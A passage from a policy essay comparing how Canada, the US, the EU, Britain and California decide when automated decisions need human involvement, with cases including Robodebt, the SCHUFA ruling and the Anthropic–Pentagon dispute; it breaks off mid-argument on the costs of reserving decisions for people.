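Canada makes organisational scoping compulsory for federal departments, which must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* before putting an automated decision system into use. In the version of 28 May 2026, officials answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The system's level depends on its risk score as a percentage of the maximum: up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything above that Level IV.

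The level determines how much people must be involved. Under the version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* that applied in 2024, a system at Level I or II could make decisions without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a person had to make the final decision, and the process needed specific points at which people could intervene. Level III also required approval from the department's deputy head, and Level IV from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The Secretariat has since revised the directive, but human involvement still increases with the level. A November 2024 draft added a duty to approve each assessment, and the current instructions for the tool include that duty.

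Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how a department filled in an older version of the form, which had a different points scale. When new information arrives about an unemployment insurance claim, officers recalculate the benefit. About 300,000 such recalculations arise each year, and during the pandemic there were more than 1.7 million. The department trained a model to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It planned to close the files with no predicted change and give officers the rest in order of priority.

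| Part of the form | The department's answers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for automating | Without the system, service would be late or inefficient | 2 |
| Risk profile, legal authority, algorithm | Clients not particularly vulnerable, stakes not very high, no new authority needed, model easy to explain | 0 |
| Decision and role of the system | Social assistance; the system supports an officer | 3 |
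| Reversibility and duration | Reversible and brief | 2 |
| Effects on rights, equality, health, finances and the environment | Little or none, in all five cases | 5 |
| Data | Personal information, several sources, links to other systems | 18 |
| Total | | 30 |

The system scored thirty points, which put it at Level I, so it needed no direct human involvement in its decisions, no outside review and no advance notice to claimants. But the department promised random spot checks, and an officer would recalculate any file that a claimant asked about. The department includes the model in its list of systems in use, *How we use advanced analytics, automation and other technologies to improve services*.

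More than half the points came from the data. The answers about harm, which are the most open to dispute, contributed seven. The department described the system as supporting an officer, but no officer looks at a file the system closes unless a spot check or an enquiry brings it up. It rated the effect on people's finances as little or none, but also recorded that in the worst case the model would close the file of someone entitled to a higher benefit. It justified its answers on reversibility, rights and equality with the same paragraph each time, about reducing the backlog.

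It also reported that the model was 90% accurate at spotting unchanged claims. This could mean that 90% of the files the model marks as unchanged really are unchanged, in which case 100 of every 1,000 closures leave someone on the wrong rate. It could also mean that the model finds 90% of the unchanged files, in which case the figure can't be used to work out how many files it closes wrongly. Level I had no reviewer to ask which was meant.

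Two features of the current tool make a low score easier to reach. Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so a department that has investigated less may get a lower risk score. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points also has its risk score cut by 15%. This reduction would take a system from 95 risk points (56%, Level III) to 80.75 (48%, Level II). If the 2024 rule on human involvement still holds, good audit trails and consultations could remove the requirement that a person make the final decision.

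The strongest argument for the procedure is that departments must post their answers online, which allows outsiders to criticise this assessment. Departments must also complete the form twice, at the start of design and again before launch, and revise it whenever the system's functions or scope change. A private lender that decides the scope of its own software does not have to give anyone such a record.

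### How American agencies decide what is high-impact

US federal agencies make a similar judgement without a points scale. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the test in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. A use is "high-impact" if the AI output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety. The memo lists purposes that agencies should presume to be high-impact, but an agency may conclude that a particular use doesn't meet the definition.

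For a high-impact use, the agency must test the system before deployment, assess its impact in writing, monitor it, train its operators, keep human oversight and offer those affected a way to appeal. OMB gave agencies a year to comply and told them to stop any use that didn't comply.

A person's involvement does not by itself take a use out of the high-impact category, but much depends on the meaning of "a principal basis". An agency whose software ranks benefit claims could argue that the ranking is only one thing its staff consider. That argument would not work in Canada, where the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive to any system that supports a decision at any point, even if an officer makes the final one. On the other hand, the American test does not add answers into a total, so a few low answers cannot offset a serious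 one. The Canadian unemployment insurance model would probably count as high-impact under the American test, because its prediction is the reason for closing a file about a government benefit.

An agency's chief AI officer can also waive some of these duties for a specific system, after assessing that system's risks in context and finding in writing that compliance would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The officer must track waivers, report them to OMB and publish a summary. This power can be useful, for example to keep a working safety system on while its paperwork is completed. But the officer works for the agency, and an agency with a large backlog can nearly always describe human review as an impediment.

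### Robodebt

The hardest case for the view that deployers should decide is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019 and used fixed rules rather than AI to look for overpaid welfare benefits. The software spread people's annual income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which the software averages to A$1,000 a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which the person earned nothing. It would therefore find an overpayment where there was none. The method is reliable only for people whose income hardly varies, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

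Staff at the Department of Human Services used to investigate such mismatches before claiming a debt, often by asking employers for pay records. This was slow, so they could examine only a small share of the mismatches. Department officials proposed removing most of that work and leaving recipients to disprove the calculation, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If recipients didn't disprove it, the department would use the average. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, took the proposal to cabinet in 2015, promising savings of more than a billion dollars.

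In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, found the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law, which based benefits on fortnightly income, yet cabinet received a proposal stating that no change in the law was necessary. Holmes found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects. When a federal judge approved a settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people.

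All three of the deployer's supposed advantages failed here. The department knew the context, since its staff had checked payslips for years for this reason. It could have changed the boundary quickly, but after a tribunal member ruled in 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt, it did not appeal and carried on until late 2019, when the government conceded a case in the Federal Court. It also did not bear the consequences, because a false debt that someone paid counted as a saving. A lender is in a similar but milder position, since its wrong refusals mostly harm the applicant.

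Defenders of the view reply that the procedure was at fault, and that a better one would have caught the error. They are partly right. A trial on a few hundred old cases, comparing averaged income with actual payslips, would have exposed the error within weeks. A published assessment would have let welfare lawyers challenge the method before the first letter went out. A rule requiring a review after tribunal defeats would have stopped the scheme more than two years earlier.

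But lawyers, tribunal members and the department's own staff all warned it, and officials who wanted the savings did not act on the warnings. The same officials would have filled in the assessment. They could have answered "no" when asked whether the clients were vulnerable or the stakes very high, as Canadian officials later did about unemployment insurance. New York City's hiring law carries a similar risk because it lets employers judge whether it covers their own software.

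The Royal Commission recommended that agencies open the rules behind automated decisions to independent experts, and that the government consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit such systems. Many people who think the deploying organisation should decide would welcome both. But if the auditor could also order a department to stop, the department would no longer make the final decision about what it delegates.

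## The view that providers should classify their own systems under supervision

Under this view, the provider that builds a system classifies it first, and a public authority supervises that judgement. The provider compares the system with lawmakers' list of risky uses, decides its legal category, and records the reasons. The authority can later ask for the record and overrule the decision. The EU's AI Act works this way for many systems that make or shape decisions about people.

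When a provider classifies its product, it determines how much it must prove before customers hand decisions to the product, which is not quite the same as making a boundary decision. If a provider puts its credit-scoring software in the high-risk category, lenders can still buy it and use it to decide on loans, within the limits of other laws. But the provider must first manage the software's risks, check its training data, test it and document it. A provider that wrongly leaves its product out of the category removes those safeguards for all its customers.

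### Why let companies judge their own products

Supporters argue that there are too many products for an authority to classify each one itself. Suppose 5,000 AI products on the market are used in hiring, lending, schooling or policing, and an authority has 20 examiners who need two weeks for each. They would review about 500 a year and take ten years to finish, by which time most of the products would have changed greatly. If every product needed approval before sale, companies would have to wait years or examiners would have to approve products they had barely looked at. Europe's authorities are not yet at full strength, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

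Supporters also argue that the provider knows the product best. It has the training data, the test results and the list of features planned for next year, and an outside examiner would have to get most of this from the provider. One classification by the provider also serves every customer. If forty banks buy the same software and each classifies it, they do the work forty times and may reach different answers.

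Supporters expect penalties and a public register to keep providers honest when they classify their own systems. The arrangement resembles income tax, where people fill in their own returns and the tax office audits some of them. It works only if cheating costs more than it saves. Suppose meeting the high-risk duties costs a provider €300,000, and a provider caught cheating must pay a €2 million fine and then meet the duties anyway. If the chance of being caught is p, cheating costs p × €2.3 million on average, which is less than the cost of complying whenever p is below about 13%. A register of providers that have claimed an exemption should raise p, because the authority, competitors and rejected applicants can see which claims to check.

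### Article 6, in order

Article 6 of the Act contains the classification rules. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives their wording after this year's changes. A system can become high-risk in either of two ways.

Under the product-safety route, a system must meet two conditions. First, it must be a product that certain EU product laws cover, or a safety component of one. Second, those laws must require a third party to assess the product before sale, although a manufacturer keeps any right it has to rely on official technical standards instead. Software that steers a surgical robot's arm would normally meet both conditions.

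The Digital Omnibus narrowed the route by no longer counting software used only for things like convenience, service efficiency or better performance as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A program that suggests when to reorder the robot's disposable parts is therefore outside the category, provided a bad suggestion can't injure a patient. The provider determines what its software is for, but the failure test applies whatever the provider intended. The Omnibus also removed machinery from the Act's own high-risk regime and required the European Commission to write matching requirements into the separate machinery regulation.

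The other route is Annex III, a list of uses that matters more for delegation because most of it concerns decisions about people. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives examples including CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, and remote biometric identification. Providers cannot change the list. The Commission can add or remove uses after considering factors such as how autonomously a system acts, whether a person can override it, and how easily the outcome can be reversed. A careful lender asks similar questions about its own decisions, but the Commission answers them once for a whole class of products.

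A system on the Annex III list can still escape the category under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The exemption applies if the system meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as putting scanned payslips into the right customer's folder.
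- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by correcting the grammar in a loan officer's refusal letter.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A lender might use such a system to notice that one branch refuses twice as many applicants as the others.
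- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as translating a foreign employment contract before an officer reads it.

The preparatory task is the easiest of these to interpret too broadly, because almost anything that happens before a decision can be called preparation. The Canadian benefits model, for example, sorted files before officers worked on them, but it also determined which files no officer would open. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 6 is narrower, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The draft's examples are classifying documents, reorganising information and supplying references to regulations, without assessing the individual case or affecting the content of the decision.

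An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions for exemption. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance, finances, reliability or behaviour. A credit score is a prediction about a particular person based on that person's data, so the provider of the lender's software cannot use the exemptions.

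The profiling rule will catch some harmless tools, but an inspector can see from the product whether it evaluates people. It is harder to establish whether the product "materially influences" decisions, because that depends on how customers use it.

### The written assessment, the register and the authority

A provider that considers its Annex III system exempt must document its assessment before selling the system or putting it into service, and give the documentation to national authorities on request. Article 49(2) also requires the provider to register itself and the system in an EU database. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access, so the public can't see which exemptions providers have claimed in areas where a mistake could lead to someone losing their liberty.

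These duties apply only to systems that the provider accepts are on the Annex III list. A provider that decides its product isn't on the list doesn't write an Article 6 assessment or register anything. The least visible way to avoid the high-risk category is therefore to describe the product's purpose so that no entry seems to fit.

Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which check products already on the market. Under Article 80 of the Act, an authority with sufficient reason to think a provider has wrongly declared an Annex III system exempt must evaluate the system. If the authority finds the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to bring the system into compliance by a deadline. A provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified the system to avoid the duties for high-risk systems. The Act as passed in 2024 set the maximum fine for breaching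 those duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

A provider that made an honest mistake and corrects it in time may therefore pay no fine. That is fair to companies working with vague rules, but it weakens the deterrent. In the earlier example, a provider that can pass off evasion as a mistake risks only the €300,000 that it should have spent anyway. Unless it is certain to be caught, waiting for the authority's letter then costs it less on average than obeying. The written assessment helps because it commits the provider to reasons that an authority can later compare with the product and the company's internal records.

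The Commission's AI Office, rather than the national authorities, supervises some systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can demand information, inspect premises, impose fines and have a system withdrawn from the market.

Powers like these matter only if someone has the staff to use them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports an open letter in which The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain complained that the most demanding duties under Europe's rules for frontier AI rest on providers' self-declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. The letter was about the makers of the most advanced models, but an authority that never reads the assessments it can request for hiring software is also relying on providers' unverified claims.

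### One CV-sorting tool, two versions

Suppose the lender advertises for loan officers and receives 400 applications. A software company offers it a CV-sorting tool in two versions. The filing version uses a trained model to work out which vacancy each application is for and copies the applicant's contact details into a standard form. A recruiter then reads all 400. The ranking version also predicts from each CV how well the applicant would do in the job, scores the applicant from 0 to 100, and lists the highest scores first.

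| Step in the test | Filing version | Ranking version |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Yes, a trained model interprets the documents | Yes |
| Is it high-risk by the product-safety route? | No | No |
| Is its use on the Annex III list? | Yes, recruitment | Yes, recruitment |
| Does it meet one of the four conditions? | Yes, a narrow procedural or preparatory task | The provider might argue that it is preparatory |
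| Does it profile people? | No | Yes, it predicts their performance at work |
| Result | Exempt | High-risk |
| What the provider must do | Write an assessment and register the tool | Meet the full high-risk requirements and register the tool |

The first step can determine whether the Act applies at all. Under the Act, an AI system must infer how to produce its outputs. If applicants typed in a vacancy number and the software moved each file to the folder with that number, it would be following a fixed rule. It would probably not count as an AI system, and the Act would then not apply to it.

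The profiling rule makes it irrelevant whether the recruiter still makes every choice, as the ranking version's provider could argue. That argument would also be weak, because a recruiter with time for only 40 CVs would never reach the other 360.

A design between the two is harder to classify. Suppose the tool sets aside every CV that doesn't mention a required banking qualification. The provider could call this a narrow procedural task, because the tool only checks whether a fact is present. An applicant with an equivalent foreign certificate would probably call it a rejection if the tool misread their CV. Studies could test whether companies classify such cases correctly, and whether a language model could do it for them.

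The exemption also applies only while the facts that justify it remain true. If the provider adds scores to the filing version in a summer update, the tool becomes high-risk even though most of its code is the same. Under Article 25, a deployer such as the lender can take on the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. If the lender's staff configured the filing version to rank applicants, the lender would be responsible for the result.

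Whether a system qualifies for an exemption based on its influence over decisions depends partly on facts that only the customer has, which weakens the claim that providers know their products best. The provider knows how the filing version works, but not whether the recruiter reads all 400 applications or stops after the first folder. The Act addresses this by classifying systems by their intended purpose, which the provider controls, and by shifting responsibility to customers who change that purpose.

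### How to read a provider's stated purpose

Because a system's classification depends heavily on its intended purpose, a provider has an incentive to sell a tool for hiring while stating in the contract that nobody should use it for hiring. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, address this problem. The Act had required guidelines by 2 February.

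In the draft, the European Commission infers a system's intended purpose from all the provider's materials, including instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policies, sales materials and technical documents. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the product's overall presentation promotes them. Suppose the software company's web page for its filing version promises to "find your five best candidates before lunch". Readers would expect a ranking tool, so the company could not rely on a line in the contract to keep its exemption. Any limits on use must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials.

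The draft is even stricter about products sold for almost any purpose. If a provider presents an assistant as suitable for a wide range of tasks and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the assistant's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A general-purpose assistant that can summarise a report can usually rank job applicants too, so its provider would have to consistently exclude such uses or accept high-risk status.

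This makes it much harder for a provider to leave the category quietly by describing its system vaguely, but the legal basis is not entirely secure. The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside that purpose. The Commission brings the two closer together than the definitions suggest when it uses foreseeability as evidence of what a provider intended. A provider could reasonably contest this in court, and the draft itself states that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

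The guidelines will not be binding even in their final form. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* notes that they will still carry weight because national authorities are expected to follow them. The compliance software company Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* advises providers that depart from the guidelines to keep a record of their reasons.

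The guidelines still appear to be in draft. The Commission extended its consultation from 23 June to 23 July 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy. Uuk's 24 November list of recent developments under the Act includes a draft template for assessing effects on fundamental rights, but no final classification guidelines.

### How the register survived

The register still covers exempt systems, although the Commission's 2025 Digital Omnibus proposal would have freed providers from registering systems they had judged exempt. The Commission reasoned that such systems pose no significant risk, so registration would be a disproportionate burden. Providers would still have had to write the assessment and produce it on request.

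A February 2026 draft by the member states' negotiators restored registration, with a shorter form. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects the governments' written comments explaining their positions. France wanted to return to the Commission's proposal. It argued that paperwork before launch was disproportionate for systems that pose no significant risk and would hold back innovation, particularly in small companies and start-ups. Sweden wanted to go further and drop the written assessment too.

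German officials defended the register, writing that without it authorities would have no clear picture of which potentially high-risk systems were in use. They also doubted that dropping it would save companies much, since registering takes little effort compared with the assessment providers must write anyway. Estonia agreed in principle with ending the duty to register but worried about "overly broad or strategic use" of the exemption, and suggested a simplified entry with the system's application and a short description.

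Germany had the better argument. The finding that these systems pose no threat, which France cited, is at that stage only the provider's own, and the register exists so that someone else can check it. An authority can request an assessment only if it knows the system exists. Without registration, authorities would still have had the formal power to reclassify exempt systems, but they would have had to find them through complaints, through news reports or by chance.

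The dispute then moved to what the form should contain. The February draft would have removed the provider's brief summary of why its system is exempt and the list of member states where the system is available. Italy objected that authorities need the summary to decide whether to start an Article 80 evaluation and which cases to take first. Ireland wanted to keep the list because an authority needs to know whether a system is in use on its territory.

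For the CV tool, an entry that reads "recruitment software, exempt" could describe either version. If the summary adds "sorts applications by vacancy and does not evaluate applicants", an official can compare the claim with the company's website in five minutes. Without a stated reason, the official has to request the full assessment for every entry that looks odd, and an authority with few staff will make fewer such requests.

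The final law kept providers' duty to register exempt systems but simplified the information they must submit. The European Union describes this registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The Commission had proposed dropping the duty, but the proposal "did not survive the negotiations", according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026). Parliament adopted the text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication.

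### A later start

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 6 itself. For systems on the Annex III list, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For systems that take the product-safety route, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on when standards and other support were ready, but the final text sets fixed dates, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. Denmark and Ireland had argued for fixed dates, which Ireland considered essential for legal certainty.

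The delay happened mainly because companies lacked the technical standards that would tell them how to comply. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared that month, and the others were still in development.

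Until December 2027, the provider of the CV tool has no legal duty under Article 6 to classify it, and nobody can judge from enforcement records whether supervision keeps such providers honest. The later date also gives companies a reason to launch early. A provider that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant rules apply can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This exemption may not last long for software that its makers constantly revise, but a company with a stable ranking tool could sell it to employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements.

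## The view that law should keep some decisions for people

The fourth view is that the law should require a person to make certain decisions even if the software has passed every test, unlike the AI Act's high-risk rules. A legislature would choose those decisions in advance for everyone, and neither the provider nor the lender could change its choice.

### Three arguments that don't depend on accuracy

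Many people would object to letting software sentence burglars even if it were more consistent than judges, its sentences led to less reoffending, and auditors found less bias in them. They could offer at least three arguments that better audit results wouldn't refute.

Supporters of this view might say that someone must be answerable for a decision. When a judge passes an unjust sentence, the prisoner knows who did it and an appeal court can criticise that judge by name. When software passes it, the court service can blame the supplier and the supplier can blame the data. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made this argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If such a weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, he argued, nobody can fairly be blamed, including the programmer, the commander and the machine, so armies should not use it. The argument assumes only that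 the software sometimes errs, so it would still apply if judges got 5% of sentences wrong and the software 2%, because nobody would be answerable for the software's errors.

A government could make the supplier compensate the victims, but that would not require anyone to defend the decision. For routine work, a named owner of the whole system, as proposed in Bara's framework, is probably enough. A loan officer doesn't need to answer personally for each request for a missing payslip. An owner in a distant office is less adequate when the decision punishes someone or uses force against them.

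Others would say that people are owed the reasons that produced a decision, given by someone who can listen to their reply and change the result. "Your score was 41 and you needed 50" may be accurate, but it gives a rejected applicant nothing to argue with. Language models can write fuller explanations, but these may not match the computation that produced the refusal. People also make up reasons afterwards, which weakens the contrast, but a lawyer can cross-examine them. The argument would be much weaker if software could report its real reasons and respond properly to objections, so it depends on what the technology can do, though not on its error rate.

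The argument from legitimacy is that the public should set the limits of delegation. A justice minister who bought sentencing software under an ordinary supply contract would change how the state punishes people without asking the legislature, which would be wrong even if the software were excellent. This argument doesn't favour people over machines, so someone who objected only on grounds of legitimacy would have no complaint if parliament debated the software and adopted it.

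### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. A company relying on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

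Credit agencies seemed able to get around this easily by calculating the scores and leaving the decisions to the banks. The EU's Court of Justice closed this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the case as the court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the decisions.

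The court applied three conditions. There must be a decision, based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. The effect was significant because, as the German court had found, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The court therefore held that calculating a score is itself the decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it.

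The court's reasoning closely follows the argument about reasons. If scoring were merely preparatory, the agency would not owe OQ an explanation because it had not decided anything, and the bank could not give her one because it generally doesn't know how the agency arrived at the score. The court also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, which companies can violate even if the person affected never invokes it.

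The court gave no figure for "strongly". If a bank's officers refuse 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, the score almost certainly counts as the decision, but it probably doesn't if they read the files and approve 40. An agency's legal position can therefore depend on how often a customer's staff disagree with its scores, which the agency may not know.

The contract exception may soon matter more than the prohibition. Regulators have read "necessary" narrowly, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed that an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The member states removed this proposal from an early compromise text, a change the campaign group EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By May, a draft from the Council of the EU (2026) included a reworded version. The governments agreed their position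 on the whole package on 21 October, and Parliament expects to agree its own in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Negotiations on a final text cannot begin until it does (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

Article 22 therefore remains in force unchanged. If the May wording became law, a lender could more easily let software alone refuse the nurse's car loan, and the nurse could ask for a person to step in only after the refusal.

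### Britain, California and nuclear weapons

Britain has already moved in that direction. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, and its rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. They keep a general prohibition on solely automated decisions, with exceptions, only for significant decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnicity or religion. For most other significant decisions, they drop the presumption that a person should decide first. A company can let software decide alone if it informs the person affected, lets them respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. A decision counts as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it, and ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful.

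Under SB 1120, a California health insurance law in force since 1 January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional can determine that a treatment isn't medically necessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Software may help with the review, but it cannot deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The prohibition doesn't include approvals. Many Californian workers don't have this protection, because federal law governs employers that fund their own health plans.

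The decision to use nuclear weapons is the best-known decision reserved for people, but the reservation has the weakest legal form. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over that decision. Their statement was political, and it did not define control or provide for inspections. The following month, Congress adopted a similar principle as American policy in its defence act. Measuring an AI system's accuracy could hardly settle whether it should make this decision, since nobody has a record of nuclear decisions to test it on.

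The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not AI that analyses radar data or recommends a response. A president with ten minutes to act on a warning of attack is formally in control even if AI produced the warning. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a satellite warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. Human control does little good unless the person has enough time and independent information to judge whether a warning is real, as Petrov did.

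### What people would hand over

If the public should set the limits, it helps to know what people want. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI. The researchers wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life. Each respondent rated one randomly chosen scenario from every area, which produced 2,601 ratings. Respondents used a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all) to rate how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

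| Area | Average (0–4) | Wanted AI to do none of it | Wanted AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |
| All nine areas | – | 16.0% | 15.0% |

Respondents chose full delegation in only 15% of ratings, and even for mental health, about two-thirds of answers allowed AI some role. They trusted an AI agent less (3.02 on a five-point scale) than a human worker (3.41) or a human-AI team (3.43).

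Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how each factor was related to how much automation respondents wanted, holding the others constant. A one-point increase in trust in the AI was associated with a 0.47-point increase in desired automation. Respondents also tended to want more automation if they wanted the AI to take the lead, had used AI for the same task or expected to save money, and less if they worried about a less fulfilling life. Neither privacy concerns nor a task's effect on the well-being of people the respondent cared about had a significant independent association with desired automation. Lubars and Tan had similarly found in 2019 that trust predicted willingness to delegate far better than risk did.

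Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work but a person keeps some involvement, oversight or final authority. Respondents' written answers only partly support this. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66.2% were requests for the AI to assist or collaborate and 48.0% were requests for it to carry out the task, with some answers including both. Only 8.8% explicitly kept review, approval or the final say for a person. Only people who wanted at least some automation received this question, so the answers exclude those most opposed to it. Some who did answer may have assumed that a person would have the final say and so not mentioned it.

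The sample is also a poor guide to what the public wants, since about 62% of respondents had a positive view of AI and 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it. More importantly, the survey covered tasks in people's own lives, such as booking a flight or managing their money. Someone who would let an agent draft their emails may still want a judge to decide whether they go to prison. Respondents' willingness to delegate varied by task, which is a reason to legislate decision by decision, but the survey doesn't show which institutional decisions a legislature should reserve for people.

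### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2025 the US defence department awarded Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was willing to support military work but refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human involvement. The department wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose (*The Claude War*, Open Magazine). When talks broke down in February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a "supply chain risk". The government more often gives that label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

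Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a separate reason for each limit. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. On surveillance, he argued that AI could assemble commercially available records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, which existing law had not anticipated and which would damage democracy. The first reason would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough. The second is closer to the arguments in this section, because more accurate surveillance could make the problem worse.

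Defence officials replied that they had no intention of doing either and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. They objected to a contractor deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. They also worried that a supplier's restrictions might interfere with an operation already under way, after commanders had planned around the tool.

According to Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California on 27 August that the Pentagon could reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else. She also ruled that it could not punish the company by labelling it a security risk, ordering other agencies to cut ties and barring military contractors from unrelated business with it.

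Anthropic had also brought a narrower case before the federal appeals court in Washington, and lost it on 25 September. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the court found "ample support" for the supply-chain label, with one judge dissenting, and that Anthropic was considering its options. The conservative commentator Eastman welcomed the ruling in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (2026), saying the court had accepted that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. The technology trade association CCIA complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened what counts as a supply-chain risk and left contractors uncertain. A vendor that limits how a government customer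 uses its product now has to consider whether it could receive the same label.

Anthropic, the department and the courts all had a say over the boundary, but none had a complete claim to set it. The department has more legitimacy in one respect, because it serves a president whom voters can remove, while Anthropic answers to its shareholders and its own rules. But the argument from legitimacy is about the public setting limits on power, and here the department was judging the limits on its own power. Its main rule on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is an internal directive that it can rewrite without a vote in Congress. The judges ruled on what the government may do to a company that refuses its terms, not on whether an AI system may select and kill a target. For those who think law should reserve such decisions for people,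 what was missing was a statute. If Congress had settled both uses, Anthropic would have had less reason to write its own limits, and the department would have had less reason to see them as a private veto.

### What it costs to keep a decision

Reserving a decision for people can do harm if software makes that decision better than they do. In the eye study by Raghu and colleagues, the network made fewer errors than individual doctors. At those error rates, a law requiring a doctor to make every diagnosis would lead to about 1,500 more wrong readings for every 100,000 images.

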